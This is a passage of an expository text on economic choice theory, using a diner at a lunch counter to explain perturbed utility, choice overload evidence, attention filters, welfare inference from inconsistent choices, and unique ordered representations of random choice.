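where c is a convex function. This is a *perturbed utility* model, because without c she would simply put all the probability on the best option. Bringing the probability of an inferior option close to zero is so costly that she chooses every option at least occasionally. At the optimum, u(x) − c′(p(x)) has the same value, say μ(S), for every option in S.

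The function c may be the same everywhere, or it may vary with the choice set or the option. Each assumption has different consequences for what an observer can see.

Suppose first that c varies with the choice set but is the same for every option in it. Since c′ is increasing, the person chooses better options more often within each set. The relation "chosen more often than in some set" therefore has no cycles, and choice frequencies reveal her ranking. But regularity can fail. Let c be λ p log p, which produces the logit rule, and let λ be 1 for the salad and sandwich pair and 4 for the full menu. If salad, the sandwich and cake have values of 10, 8 and 5, the diner chooses the sandwich 12% of the time from the pair. From the full menu, she chooses salad 53% of the time, the sandwich 32% and cake 15%. The sandwich's share nearly triples when cake is added, though she still chooses salad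 most often.

If c instead varies with the option but not with the set, the set affects a person's choices only through μ(S). So when she moves from one set to another, the shares of the options in both sets must all rise, all fall or all stay the same. Here the condition that rules out circles applies to sets instead of options. A new option's share must come from the existing options, so all their shares fall and regularity holds. But the order of the options by frequency can change. If c is p log p for salad and twice that for the sandwich, adding a popular cake could cut salad from 60% to 15% and the sandwich from 40% to only 20%.

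| The cost function varies with | Can two options swap places by frequency? | Can adding an option raise another's share? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the set nor the option | No | No |
| The choice set only | No | Yes |
| The option only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

If c may vary freely with both the option and the choice set, the model can fit any choice frequencies that give every option a positive probability. For given average probabilities P_S, the rational inattention formula solves a problem of this kind with cost λ p(x) log [p(x) / P_S(x)]. This cost also varies with both, but an analyst can't choose P_S to fit the data, because it must follow from the person's beliefs and the unit cost of information.

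Frick's threshold model and the version of perturbed utility in which λ rises as the choice set grows both describe people who discriminate less between options in larger sets. The models differ in how often people choose clearly inferior options. The diner with a tolerance of 3 never takes cake from the full menu, while the diner with λ equal to 4 takes it 15% of the time.

### Costs that leave the ranking alone

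Some costs of thinking make people dislike large menus without affecting what they choose from them. Pietro Ortoleva (2013) models someone who dislikes large menus because finding the best option takes more thought, but who expects to always find it. Frick contrasts this with the threshold model, in which people sometimes fail to choose the best option because they can't identify it. Like the linear temptation cost of Gul and Pesendorfer, Ortoleva's cost shows only in preferences over menus (in his model, over lotteries whose prizes are menus), because it applies to the menu as a whole.

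In Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver's (2010) model, a person decides how hard to think about her own tastes before she chooses. The cost of that thinking is the same whatever she then orders, so the cost itself can't change how she ranks the dishes. But the menu affects how much thought is worthwhile, and a diner may rank the salad and the sandwich differently after thinking hard than after a quick glance. Her choices can therefore still depend on the menu through what she has learned about her tastes.

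*Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) models a person who may regret choosing an ordinary option when another turns out to be better, but never considers that she might regret taking the default, such as leaving without buying. The model calculates regret for ordinary options as in earlier work by Sarver. A larger set offers more chances that something else would have been better, which lowers the value of every ordinary option by the same amount. Her ranking of the ordinary options therefore stays the same, while the default moves up relative to all of them.

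A blurred ranking can also lead someone to buy nothing. Frick notes that if walking away has a fixed value, a person may never walk away from a single good product but sometimes walk away from many, because her tolerance is then large enough to make leaving acceptable. In that case, the same blurring can also affect which product she buys.

### Making the same options harder to understand

One can test whether processing costs affect choices by varying those costs without changing the options. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) does this in an online experiment in which 2,135 people made 12,297 choices. Together, the participants faced every possible subset of a list of lotteries. They had to solve a simple cognitive task to understand the lotteries, and the task came in three levels of difficulty. The default option was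 worse than the alternatives but took no effort to evaluate.

Each participant faced the same choice set at all three cost levels. Aguiar and colleagues estimated that 24.07% of people missed their best option at the highest cost because they hadn't considered everything, compared with 17.34% at the intermediate cost and 3.76% at the lowest. These estimates assume that people's attention follows the logit attention rule and that they maximise expected utility with constant relative risk aversion. Statistical tests did not reject either assumption.

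Random utility, which assumes that people consider every option, did worse. It failed at the intermediate cost and when Aguiar and colleagues pooled all three cost levels. It described choices well at the highest and lowest costs separately, but only with a different distribution of preferences for each. The lotteries were the same at every cost, so there is no obvious reason for people's tastes to have changed. A model can therefore fit the choice frequencies at one cost level and still be wrong about people's preferences. Under logit attention, a single distribution of preferences was enough to describe choices at all three levels.

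The experiment has two limitations as evidence for the mechanism. The cost fell from one round to the next while the choice set stayed the same, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, although Aguiar and colleagues didn't tell participants that the options hadn't changed. They also compared random utility only with models in which people overlook options. Models in which people see every option but can't distinguish those of similar value might explain some of the same mistakes.

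In the experiments reported in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin found that most participants examined options one at a time and stopped when they reached one that was good enough. This standard changed with the environment. This kind of satisficing doesn't by itself make choice frequencies violate regularity. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean later showed that satisficing is a special case of random utility if the standard is fixed and the distribution of search orders is the same for every choice set.

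Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) tested rational inattention in the laboratory. Participants adjusted their attention to incentives broadly as the theory predicts, but their behavior was inconsistent with Matějka and McKay's assumption that the cost of information is proportional to the reduction in entropy. A more general cost function fitted best. It allowed a more flexible response to incentives and made some states harder to tell apart than others.

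The formula still holds if the total cost is not proportional to the reduction in entropy but depends on it in some other way, with λ then being the marginal cost of information. But it doesn't allow some states to be harder to tell apart than others, because the probabilities in a given choice problem depend on the state only through the payoffs. If every option has the same payoff in two states, choices must be equally accurate in both, even if one state is much easier to recognise. The diner would have to be as good at telling cod from haddock as at telling cod from carrots, if the same money were at stake. The experiments therefore support the idea that people put effort into getting information when it is useful, but not the exact score u(x) + λ log P_S(x).

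### Do people walk away from large sets?

The best-known evidence that large sets are hard to choose from comes from a study published in 2000, for which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam stall in a grocery store. The stall sometimes offered 24 jams to taste and sometimes 6. The large display drew 60% of the shoppers who passed it, and the small one drew 40%. Only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one.

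Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam when there were 6 kinds and under 2% when there were 24. The large display may have attracted more people with little interest in jam, but that would lower only the share of buyers among those who stopped, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Later studies often found no such effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 participants and found four factors that help explain when overload occurs: the complexity of the choice set, the difficulty of the task, people's goals, and their uncertainty about their own preferences.

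The number of options alone is a poor measure of processing costs. Tyson and Frick don't rely on it, since they only compare a set with its own subsets. Under their assumptions, a set of 24 very different jams might be easier to choose from than some other set of six similar ones.

Aguiar and colleagues found no statistical support for choice overload, which they define as choosing the default more often from larger sets. Neither random utility nor any of the attention models they tested can produce that pattern. This is evidence against a strong tendency to fall back on the default in this experiment, but people may struggle with a large set and still choose something other than the default.

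Comparing how often people choose the default can also miss overload. A larger set usually contains something that more people like, and their move away from the default may hide the effect of others giving up and choosing it. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022), Mark Dean, Dilip Ravindran and Jörg Stoye argue that standard tests are underpowered partly for this reason. They propose tests that use the restrictions random utility places on choices from many sets. In new experimental data, they found strong evidence of overload that the usual comparison would probably have missed.

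### Hard comparisons or different tastes?

Even choices between two options can seem to show that some comparisons are harder than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives an example from a snack experiment in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If participants all had the same tastes and made fewer mistakes when the difference in value was larger, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. One might conclude from the lower figure that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit snacks.

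But people who find every comparison easy and never make mistakes can produce the same figures if their tastes differ. Suppose 58% of participants rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last, and 3% rank KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's last. The other 39% rank fruit snacks first, with 23% of participants preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16% preferring M&M's to KitKat. KitKat then beats M&M's in 58 + 3 + 23 = 84% of choices, and the other two percentages also match.

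The paper develops a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular formula for either tastes or difficulty, and applies it to the snack experiment and to another in which people judged how similar images were. Differences between people explained both sets of results well without any variation in difficulty. The opposite explanation, in which everyone has the same tastes but some pairs are harder to compare, accounted for less of the actual data, though it would have accounted for more of the randomly generated data. So allowing for different tastes doesn't fit better just because it is more flexible.

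These tests use choices from pairs, so they don't show whether adding a third option makes the first two harder to compare. Differences in taste can't explain every pattern in these choices. If 90% of people choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, at least 80% must do both. If their rankings are fixed and they make no mistakes, those people must also choose A over C. So if only 60% chose A over C, that would be evidence that people find A and C hard to compare.

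## What choices reveal when the ranking moves

Suppose a friend wants to order the diner the lunch that is best for her. If the diner had a fixed ranking, a few of her past choices would be enough to guide the friend. But with a willpower limit of w = 2, she chooses salad over the sandwich, the sandwich over cake, and cake over salad, and she takes the sandwich from the full menu. By her commitment utility u, which represents her judgment in advance, salad is best and cake is worst. The friend sees only her choices, and what they imply about her depends on the friend's assumptions.

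### Options she never takes

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare ranking that makes no assumption about why people choose as they do. It places x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this relation *unambiguous choice* and write it x P\* y. If the person has chosen x when y was available and y when x was available, P\* does not rank them.

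At w = 2, the diner never takes cake when there is a sandwich, so P\* ranks the sandwich above cake. She never takes salad when there is cake, so P\* ranks cake above salad. P\* doesn't rank salad against the sandwich, because she takes salad when those are the only two dishes and the sandwich from the full menu. A friend who relied on P\* to choose between salad and cake would order the cake, which the diner considers the worst dish on the menu whenever she thinks about it in advance.

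The diner with the squared temptation cost differs in one choice, taking salad when cake is the only alternative. P\* then ranks salad and the sandwich above cake but not against each other, which agrees with u on the pairs it ranks. At w = 1, P\* is complete but ranks cake first, salad second and the sandwich last, even though cake is the worst dish by u.

P\* need not be transitive, as the choices at w = 2 show, but it can never form a cycle. If each of several options were above the next and the last were above the first, the person could not choose any of them when offered all at once, because she never takes an option when the one above it is available. But she has to choose something. This argument depends on her choice from the whole set, which Bernheim and Rangel illustrate with an example that has the same pattern as the diner's choices at w = 2. The three dishes form a cycle if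 the analyst looks only at pairs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely only on choices between two options.

The main argument for P\* is that it never ranks anything in a set above the option a person chooses from that set. A ranking that put x above y, even though she once chose y when x was available, would imply that she could have done better on that occasion. Any other ranking that avoids this can therefore include only comparisons already in P\*, and fewer of them.

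An option can also count as best in a set even if she doesn't choose it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but walks away when there are thirty. Under P\*, walking away may be best for her, or strawberry may be best and thirty jams may be too many to deal with.

Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide welfare judgments simply because they are the person's choices, and they don't present P\* as a way to discover a hidden ranking such as u. On that reading, ranking cake above salad follows from counting only the diner's lunchtime choices and is not a mistake about her.

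### Attention filters

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu and colleagues start instead from a fixed preference and a person who may overlook some of the options. Write Γ(S) for the options she considers when the choice set is S. She picks her favorite among these. Γ is an *attention filter* if

Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S),

where S \ x is the set S without x. In other words, removing an option she wasn't considering doesn't change what she considers. This is the deterministic counterpart of monotonic attention. It fits someone who is unaware of an option and doesn't know that she is missing anything. It also fits someone who decides which options are worth inspecting, because if she didn't want to inspect a second dish while an ignored third one was on the menu, she has no reason to want to once it is gone. The exception is a menu that itself tells her something about the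 dishes.

With an attention filter, removing an option that a decision maker ignores does not change which options she considers. So if she chooses x from a set S but not from S \ y, she must have considered y and preferred x. These inferences can be combined by transitivity, and Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that no other preferences can be inferred from her choices.

When cake disappears from the full menu, the diner switches from the sandwich to salad, so she prefers the sandwich to cake. The friend can infer nothing else, because removing salad from the full menu doesn't change her choice, and removing the rejected dish from a pair leaves only the dish she took. Salad could be anywhere in her ranking. She may like it best and overlook it whenever there is cake, or she may like it least and choose it over the sandwich only because she overlooks the sandwich. The inference is the same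 for the diner with the squared cost, since it depends on two choices that she and the diner at w = 2 both make.

The friend learns about someone's preferences only when her choices are inconsistent. If her choices satisfy the weak axiom, she may be considering every dish or only the one she takes, so under this approach they reveal nothing about her ranking, whereas P\* would rank every pair.

The lunch counter example also cannot test the assumption. Choices contradict it only if the inferred preferences form a cycle, which can't happen with three dishes because all the inferences come from the full menu and put the same dish on top. All 24 choice functions therefore fit some attention filter. With four or more options, some choice functions fit no attention filter.

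Even so, the inference is correct for a tempted diner who overlooks nothing. In the willpower, convex-cost and craving models, removing a dish she didn't take can change her choice only if that dish was the most tempting. Taking the most tempting dish requires no self-control, so she could have had its full commitment utility, u. If she took another dish instead, it must have a higher u. In the willpower model, the dishes she has enough willpower to choose form an attention filter, so the choices of someone with limited willpower never rule out inattention.

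The same inference can go wrong for a diner who distinguishes less finely between dishes as the menu grows. Suppose the counter sells salad worth 10, soup worth 9 and a sandwich worth 8. With all three dishes available, her tolerance is 3, so she accepts any of them and takes the sandwich because it is nearest the till. When the soup runs out, her tolerance falls to 1 and she takes the salad. The friend, assuming an attention filter, would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sandwich to the soup.

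### Working back from a procedure

Drawing more definite conclusions requires a more specific account of how a person chooses. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one ranking that reflects her welfare, and that a known process distorts it. The analyst specifies a *distortion function* D, which lists all the rankings the person might display for each possible welfare ranking. A welfare ranking is consistent with the data if every ranking the person displays is on its list.

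In their example, someone reads options a, b and c in alphabetical order. On Mondays he behaves as if he ranked them c, a, b, and on Fridays as if he ranked them a, c, b. P\* leaves a and c unranked. Suppose he satisfices, taking the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Mondays he passes over a to take c, so a isn't good enough that day, and c must be better. On Fridays his standard is lower and he stops at a. Only the welfare ranking c, a, b fits both days' choices.

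The diner's ranking changes with the menu, as the ranking here changes with the day of the week. Suppose the friend knows only that she chooses salad when the only options are salad and a sandwich, but chooses the sandwich from the full menu. Suppose the friend also assumes that limited willpower explains the difference.

- Adding cake changed her choice, so cake must be the most tempting dish. She could therefore have taken it, and since she took the sandwich, the sandwich has a higher u than cake.
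- The sandwich was within her limit with cake on the menu, so it must also be within her limit without cake. Since she then took salad, salad has a higher u than the sandwich.
- The sandwich must also be more tempting than salad, because cake put only salad out of reach.

Two choices thus reveal her whole rankings by u and by v, though not the sizes of the differences. Models with a convex cost or a craving give the same two rankings from the same two choices. The conclusion depends heavily on temptation being the cause, but hardly at all on which of these models is right.

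| Assumption | What follows at w = 2 | What follows under the squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| None about the procedure (P\*) | Sandwich above cake, cake above salad | Salad and sandwich above cake |
| Attention filter | Sandwich above cake | Sandwich above cake |
| Limited willpower | Salad, sandwich, cake | No ranking fits |
| Convex temptation cost | Salad, sandwich, cake | Salad, sandwich, cake |

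Unlike the first row, the third can be refuted by data, which is an advantage. Rubinstein and Salant would discard any conjecture that the data contradict and keep every welfare ranking that fits at least one remaining conjecture.

Inferring preferences from a choice procedure can even reverse the ranking given by unambiguous choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a shop, which holds two products. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop always gives the space to y. She therefore never takes x when the shop has y, so P\* ranks y above x. But she takes z when the shop has x, y, z and t, switches to x when y sells out, and switches to t when z sells out too. Under an attention filter, the first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and the second shows that she prefers x to z. Together they imply that she prefers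 x to y, which is her true preference in the example.

A reversal in Rubinstein and Salant's paper is harder to accept. A person asked twice to rank four options answers c, b, a, d and then d, b, a, c, putting b above a both times. Suppose that whenever he reverses two options by mistake, he also reverses everything between them in his true ranking. Then his true ranking can only be c, a, b, d or d, a, b, c, and both put a above b. If it is c, a, b, d, his first answer swaps only a and b, while his second reverses the whole ranking. The logic is sound, but an adviser would need very good evidence about how people make mistakes before telling someone that he prefers a to b.

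### One reversal, several causes

At least four different diners could make the same choices as the one with the squared cost.

- One finds salad too hard to choose when the cake and the sandwich are both there.
- Another thinks of only two dishes, cake first and then the sandwich, and forgets the salad.
- A third can't tell salad from the sandwich on a longer menu and takes whichever is nearer the till.
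- The last takes the cake as a sign that the counter has a good baker, and so expects better bread.

If the friend orders for the diner, salad is right for the first three diners and the sandwich is right for the last. If the diner orders for herself, the friend could help the tempted diner by finding a counter without cake, the forgetful one by mentioning the salad, and the third by explaining how the two dishes differ. The last needs no help. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) argues more generally that standard choice data mix up what people like with what they perceive, so separating the two requires another kind of data.

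Choices between menus can identify temptation. All four diners would eat salad whether or not the counter also sold cake. But if they chose a counter in the morning, the tempted diner would prefer the one that sold only salad, while the forgetful diner would have no reason to prefer either. A diner who dislikes making decisions might also avoid the counter with cake, but she would feel the same if it sold something dull instead of cake.

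This test can't distinguish temptation from forgetting for the choices at w = 2. A diner who forgets salad whenever there is cake makes the same choices, and if she knows this about herself, she will want the cake gone as much as someone who expects to give in to it. Telling the diner at lunchtime that there is salad would distinguish the two cases. Only the forgetful diner would switch to salad, because the tempted one already knew it was there.

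Other kinds of evidence can help test the remaining explanations. A diner who learns beforehand how good the baker is should stop reacting to the cake. To test for costly information, an experimenter can record how a person's choices vary with facts the person could have found out, such as what the van delivered that morning. Caplin and Dean, in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, derive a test that uses such data and show limits on how precisely one can recover the costs of attention.

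An experimenter can also observe the search. Eye tracking shows whether the diner looked at the salad, though she could look at it without seriously considering it. Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded what people would have chosen if forced to stop at any given moment. If the diner's provisional choice was salad and she then switched to the sandwich, she can't have overlooked the salad. Response times are weaker evidence. A long pause over the full menu would suggest that she was weighing the salad rather than forgetting it, but she might hesitate either because she was tempted or because she found the dishes hard to compare.

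A shop can change which products it highlights without changing the menu. Rubinstein and Salant consider a customer for whom highlighting can only improve a product's position. If she ranks an unhighlighted product above another, whether or not the other is highlighted, she must really prefer it, since highlighting didn't help it. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) give each product a basic utility and a bonus for being highlighted. Their model can be tested on a single customer, whose choice must stay the same if the shop stops highlighting something she didn't buy.

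### Caution or commitment

Bernheim and Rangel allow for evidence of this kind. They define a choice situation as a choice set plus an *ancillary condition*, which is anything about the situation, such as the time of day, that may affect the choice but that a planner regards as irrelevant to welfare. The analyst then decides which situations count as evidence.

Suppose the diner at w = 2 sometimes orders in the morning, before she can see the cake. She orders salad whenever she can, and the sandwich over cake. If both morning and lunchtime choices count, salad and cake become unranked, since she has taken each over the other, and only the sandwich is still above cake. Adding the morning choices removes a doubtful conclusion but doesn't produce a new one. Rubinstein and Salant object that P\* tends to become less informative like this as evidence accumulates. If only the morning choices count,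 P\* coincides with her ranking by u. Some people would trust the morning choices because she makes them away from temptation, and others would trust the lunchtime choices because she doesn't know how much she wants the cake until then. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle which to trust.

They do allow evidence to exclude a choice when the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only left, although they know traffic comes from the right. In the later *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim restricts mistakes to cases where someone is wrong about what an option will lead to. Forgetting the salad would plausibly qualify, but eating a cake whose consequences she fully understands would not, even if an adviser thinks she cares too much about sugar. Her wish in the morning to avoid the cake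 is then a second choice that also deserves respect, and it conflicts with her choice to eat it.

Bernheim urges caution because recovering a single preference forces economists to take strong positions on mental processes they barely understand. He would rather accept an incomplete answer. If someone will pay anything from $3 to $5 for an object depending on how the question is put, he would conclude only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. He also doubts that there is always a preference to recover, because people may weigh up the different sides of an experience only when they have to choose. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* similarly objects that psychology does not support the idea of a consistent chooser hidden beneath people's actual choices. Oliver argues in *On choice inconsistency* that a planner can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is the error,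 and that the person may regard neither as a mistake. Sen's guest with the apples, for example, would see nothing wrong with either choice.

Manzini and Mariotti defend the use of models in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014). When choices conflict, a planner needs a reliable "way to disrespect choice", a phrase Ferreira quotes from them in *Which choices merit deference*. Ferreira discusses two candidates. One is to trust only choices that stay the same across contexts, which leaves the planner with nothing to say about the rest. The other is to trust only choices that follow deliberation, which requires evidence about how each choice was made. Rees-Jones reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (2024) that applied researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to choose unwisely.

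The diner's case slightly favors using a model. From her lunchtime choices at w = 2, P\* ranks cake above salad, even though it is meant to be the cautious option, while an attention filter leaves the two unranked. Avoiding P\*'s conclusion requires deciding which of her choices count, which seems hard without some idea of why she makes them. A model makes that idea explicit and may imply something testable, such as that she will switch if someone mentions the salad. But the full ranking from the temptation models is only as good as the evidence that she is tempted, and her choices from menus provide no such evidence.

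Until the friend has such evidence, the safest comparison is between the sandwich and cake. Both diners rank the sandwich higher under temptation, an attention filter and P\*, and also under the theory about the baker when cake is on the menu. Only a blurred ranking leaves some doubt, because a diner who can barely tell the two apart may choose the sandwich because it is closer to the till.

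## Why ordering the types makes a random choice representation unique

An economist who knows only how often each option is chosen from each menu, and not which diner chose it, must infer what types of diner there are. Usually, many combinations of types fit the same frequencies. One way to get a unique answer is to assume that the types can be ordered so that, from any menu, a type higher in the order never chooses a lower-ranked option than a type below it.

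### Two populations with the same frequencies

Suppose a lunch counter sells two main dishes, a and b, and two desserts, c and d. Write abcd for the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. In one population, half the customers rank the dishes abcd and half rank them badc. In another, half rank them abdc and half bacd. In both populations, everyone takes a main dish if the menu has one, and customers split evenly between a and b when both are available. When the menu has only the two desserts, they split evenly between c and d. The two populations therefore produce the same choice frequencies from every menu.

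Peter Fishburn published this example in 1998. The frequencies show that half the customers prefer a to b and that half prefer c to d, but not whether these are the same people. They are the same people in the first population and opposite halves in the second.

*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example in which voters rank four transport policies: regional rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion pricing (c), and bike lanes (d). Suburban commuters have the ranking abdc. Suppose they make up 37.5% of voters, while 25% have abcd, 25% have badc and 12.5% have bacd. A politician whose policy would help suburban commuters wants to know how many there are. Even with polls on every subset of the four policies, she could conclude only that they make up between 25% and 62.5% of voters.

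Moving equal shares of voters from abdc to abcd and from bacd to badc leaves the poll results unchanged. Only 12.5% of voters have bacd, so this can lower the share of suburban commuters by at most 12.5 points, to 25%. Moving voters in the other direction can raise it by up to 25 points, to 62.5%.

With three options and fixed preferences, however, the choice frequencies determine the share of customers with each ranking. When salad disappears from the full lunch menu, the customers who switch to the sandwich are those who rank salad first and the sandwich second. In the first table of frequencies, 30% of customers chose the sandwich from the full menu and 80% chose it over cake alone, so 50% must have the ranking salad ≻ sandwich ≻ cake. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings.

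With four dishes, there are too many rankings for the choice frequencies to determine the share of customers who hold each one. The frequencies contain 17 independent numbers: one from each of the six pairs, two from each of the four sets of three, and three from the full menu. The shares of the 24 rankings are 23 unknowns, since they must add up to one. If customers may also violate the weak axiom, the same problem arises with three dishes, because there are 24 choice functions and only five independent numbers.

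### Preferences that line up

*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) restores uniqueness by starting from an order of the options, such as from healthiest to least healthy. A collection of preferences is *single-crossing* if the people who hold them can be lined up so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers the one higher in that order stands ahead of everyone who prefers the lower one. The preference between any two options then switches at most once along the line. If a mix of such preferences reproduces the choice frequencies, no other single-crossing mix does.

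Suppose we rank the dishes at the four-dish counter a, b, c, d, from highest to lowest. The first population is single-crossing because customers with abcd prefer the higher dish in every pair, which places them above customers with badc. The second population is not single-crossing. Customers with abdc would have to be above those with bacd because they prefer a to b, but below them because they prefer d to c. If we rank d above c instead, the second population is single-crossing and the first isn't. So an analyst can use an order to choose between Fishburn's two populations, but the choice depends on how she ranks the desserts, c and d.

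Some choice frequencies that come from fixed preferences cannot come from a single-crossing mix. Apesteguia and colleagues show that frequencies have such a mix exactly when they satisfy Monotonicity, which is another name for regularity, and Centrality. Centrality concerns any three options x, y and z, in that order. Suppose some people choose y when all three are available. They prefer y to x, and so does everyone behind them in the line. Only those who choose x from all three therefore prefer x to y, so the share choosing x must be the same whether or not z is available. By the same reasoning, the share choosing z must be the same whether or not x is available.

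The first lunch table fails this test. If the sandwich is in the middle, salad should have the same share against the sandwich alone as on the full menu, but it has 70% against the sandwich and 50% on the full menu. Putting salad or cake in the middle fails in a similar way, so no order of the dishes makes those customers' preferences single-crossing.

### One number for each customer

Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu still order the types but don't require each type to maximise a fixed preference. Any choice function may be a type, as long as all the types are comparable with one another. They prove that every random choice function then has exactly one progressive representation. They use the same ordering for every choice set, but Yildiz describes the three-step construction for any family of orderings >_S.

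1. For each choice set S, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each option that people choose from S. The segment for x has length ρ(x, S), and the segments follow the ordering >_S from left to right, with the highest-ranked option first.
2. Draw a single number r at random from the interval, with every value equally likely.
3. From each choice set S, choose the option whose segment contains r.

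Since r is the same for every choice set, each value of r gives a complete choice function. r lands in the segment for x with probability ρ(x, S), so the mixture reproduces the observed frequencies. As r rises, the choice from each set either stays the same or moves down the ordering for that set, so any two of the resulting types are comparable. The choice function changes only when r passes the end of a segment, so there are finitely many types. Each type's weight is the distance between one endpoint and the next.

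Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu construct the types from lowest to highest. Their first type chooses the lowest-ranked option that anyone chooses from each set, and each later type chooses a higher-ranked option than the type before it in at least one set. This gives the same types and weights as starting from the highest type.

At the three-dish counter, segments can end at no more than five points inside the interval, one for each pair of dishes and two for the full menu. A progressive representation therefore has at most six types. Their weights add up to one, so there are five unknowns and five independent choice frequencies. These two counts are equal for any number of options, but the number of rankings grows much faster than either.

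A type in this representation need not maximise anything. When the dishes in the first lunch table are ordered by healthiness, the procedure assigns 20% of customers to a type that chooses salad over the sandwich, the sandwich over cake, and cake over salad, even though fixed preferences generated the table.

### Why no other ordered mix fits

Suppose an analyst finds a progressive representation in some other way. The analyst can line up its types from highest to lowest along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each type a length equal to its weight.

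For any choice set S, the choice can only stay the same or move down >_S as we move right along the line. The people who choose the top option therefore occupy the first segment of the line, those who choose the next option occupy the second, and so on. Each segment must be as long as the observed share of its option, so these are the same segments that the procedure drew for S. Since this is true of every choice set, the person at each point on the line makes the choices that the procedure assigns to that point. The two representations therefore have the same types and weights.

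In Yildiz's own argument, we remove one type at a time. From each set, the highest type must choose the best option, according to >_S, that anyone chooses from that set. Its weight is the smallest of these options' shares. It can't be larger, because the type contributes its whole weight to each of those shares. If it were smaller, the next type would have to make all the same choices, and so would not be a different type. After removing the highest type, we repeat the reasoning for the rest.

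Neither proof requires comparing the orderings for different choice sets. An analyst can rank salad above the sandwich when cake is unavailable and below it when cake is available, and the frequencies will still have exactly one progressive representation. The proofs would also work if the choice sets had no options in common, or if the analyst had data on only some of the sets.

However, the representation is unique only for a given family of orderings, so the same data can have several. The lunch counter has 48 possible families. Reversing every ordering in a family reverses the order of the types but doesn't change the types themselves, so the same frequencies could have up to 24 different progressive representations.

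### Recovering willpower from frequencies

Suppose half the lunch counter's customers have a willpower limit of w = 3, 30% have w = 2 and 20% have w = 1. All the customers agree on the commitment utility u, which ranks salad first and cake last, and on how tempting each dish is. Adding up the choices of the three groups gives these frequencies.

| Choice set | Salad | Sandwich | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
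| Salad, sandwich | 100% | 0% | – |
| Salad, cake | 50% | – | 50% |
| Sandwich, cake | – | 80% | 20% |
| All three | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Nobody takes the sandwich when the only alternative is salad, but 30% do when there is also cake, which violates regularity. (The table differs from the first lunch table only in its top row, where salad had 70%.)

If we now order the dishes by u in every choice set and apply the procedure, the segments end at 0.5 and 0.8. Across all menus, customers with r up to 0.5 make the same choices as people with w = 3, those between 0.5 and 0.8 make the same choices as people with w = 2, and those above 0.8 make the same choices as people with w = 1. The procedure thus recovers all three types and their shares without using v or w.

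This works because someone with more willpower can choose any dish that someone with less willpower can choose, and perhaps a better one. The same argument applies whenever people agree on u and differ only in how good their best reachable option is, for instance because some pay attention to more of the menu. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu also cover people who differ in how hard they find self-control, which they model by multiplying a linear or convex temptation cost by a number α that varies from person to person. People with a higher α never choose a less tempting dish than people with a lower α, so one can order the types by temptation. At the lunch counter, that ordering is the reverse of the ordering by u, and both give the same representation.

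The ordered representation also makes it easy to compare populations. Suppose that at a second counter, 60% of customers have w = 3, 30% have w = 2 and 10% have w = 1. At each position in the line, the customer at the second counter chooses at least as well as the one at the first. So in every choice set, the share of people who choose any given dish or a better one is at least as high at the second counter. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu prove that the converse also holds, so choice frequencies alone are enough to show that one population chooses at least as well as another at every position in the line.

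But the procedure returns an ordered population even when the real one has no order. Suppose half the customers always overlook salad, half always overlook the sandwich, and all of them choose the best remaining dish by u. The first group chooses better between the sandwich and cake, but the second chooses better between salad and the sandwich, so the two groups cannot be ordered. Customers split evenly between the dishes in each pair, and on the full menu half take the sandwich and half take salad. With the dishes ordered by u, the procedure assigns half the customers to a type that overlooks nothing, although every customer overlooks something. It assigns the other half to a type that takes the worse dish from every pair and the sandwich from the full menu.

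Since every set of frequencies has a progressive representation, finding one is not evidence that people differ in willpower or attention. To test such a claim, an analyst has to restrict the types further. One restriction that Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu study is *less-is-more*, under which a person who chooses x from a set must choose x or something better from any subset that contains x. This fits people who choose worse from longer menus, and all three willpower types satisfy it.

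A progressive representation with only less-is-more types exists exactly when the choice frequencies satisfy *U-regularity*. This condition requires that, for any option x that people choose from the large set, the share who choose x or something better is at least as high in every smaller set that contains x. The willpower table satisfies it. From the full menu, 80% take the sandwich or something better, and the share is 100% when the only alternative is salad and 80% when it is cake. The frequencies for customers who overlook a dish violate it, because all of them take the sandwich or something better from the full menu but only half do when choosing between the sandwich and cake. An analyst could therefore tell that the ordered, less-is-more explanation does not fit these customers.

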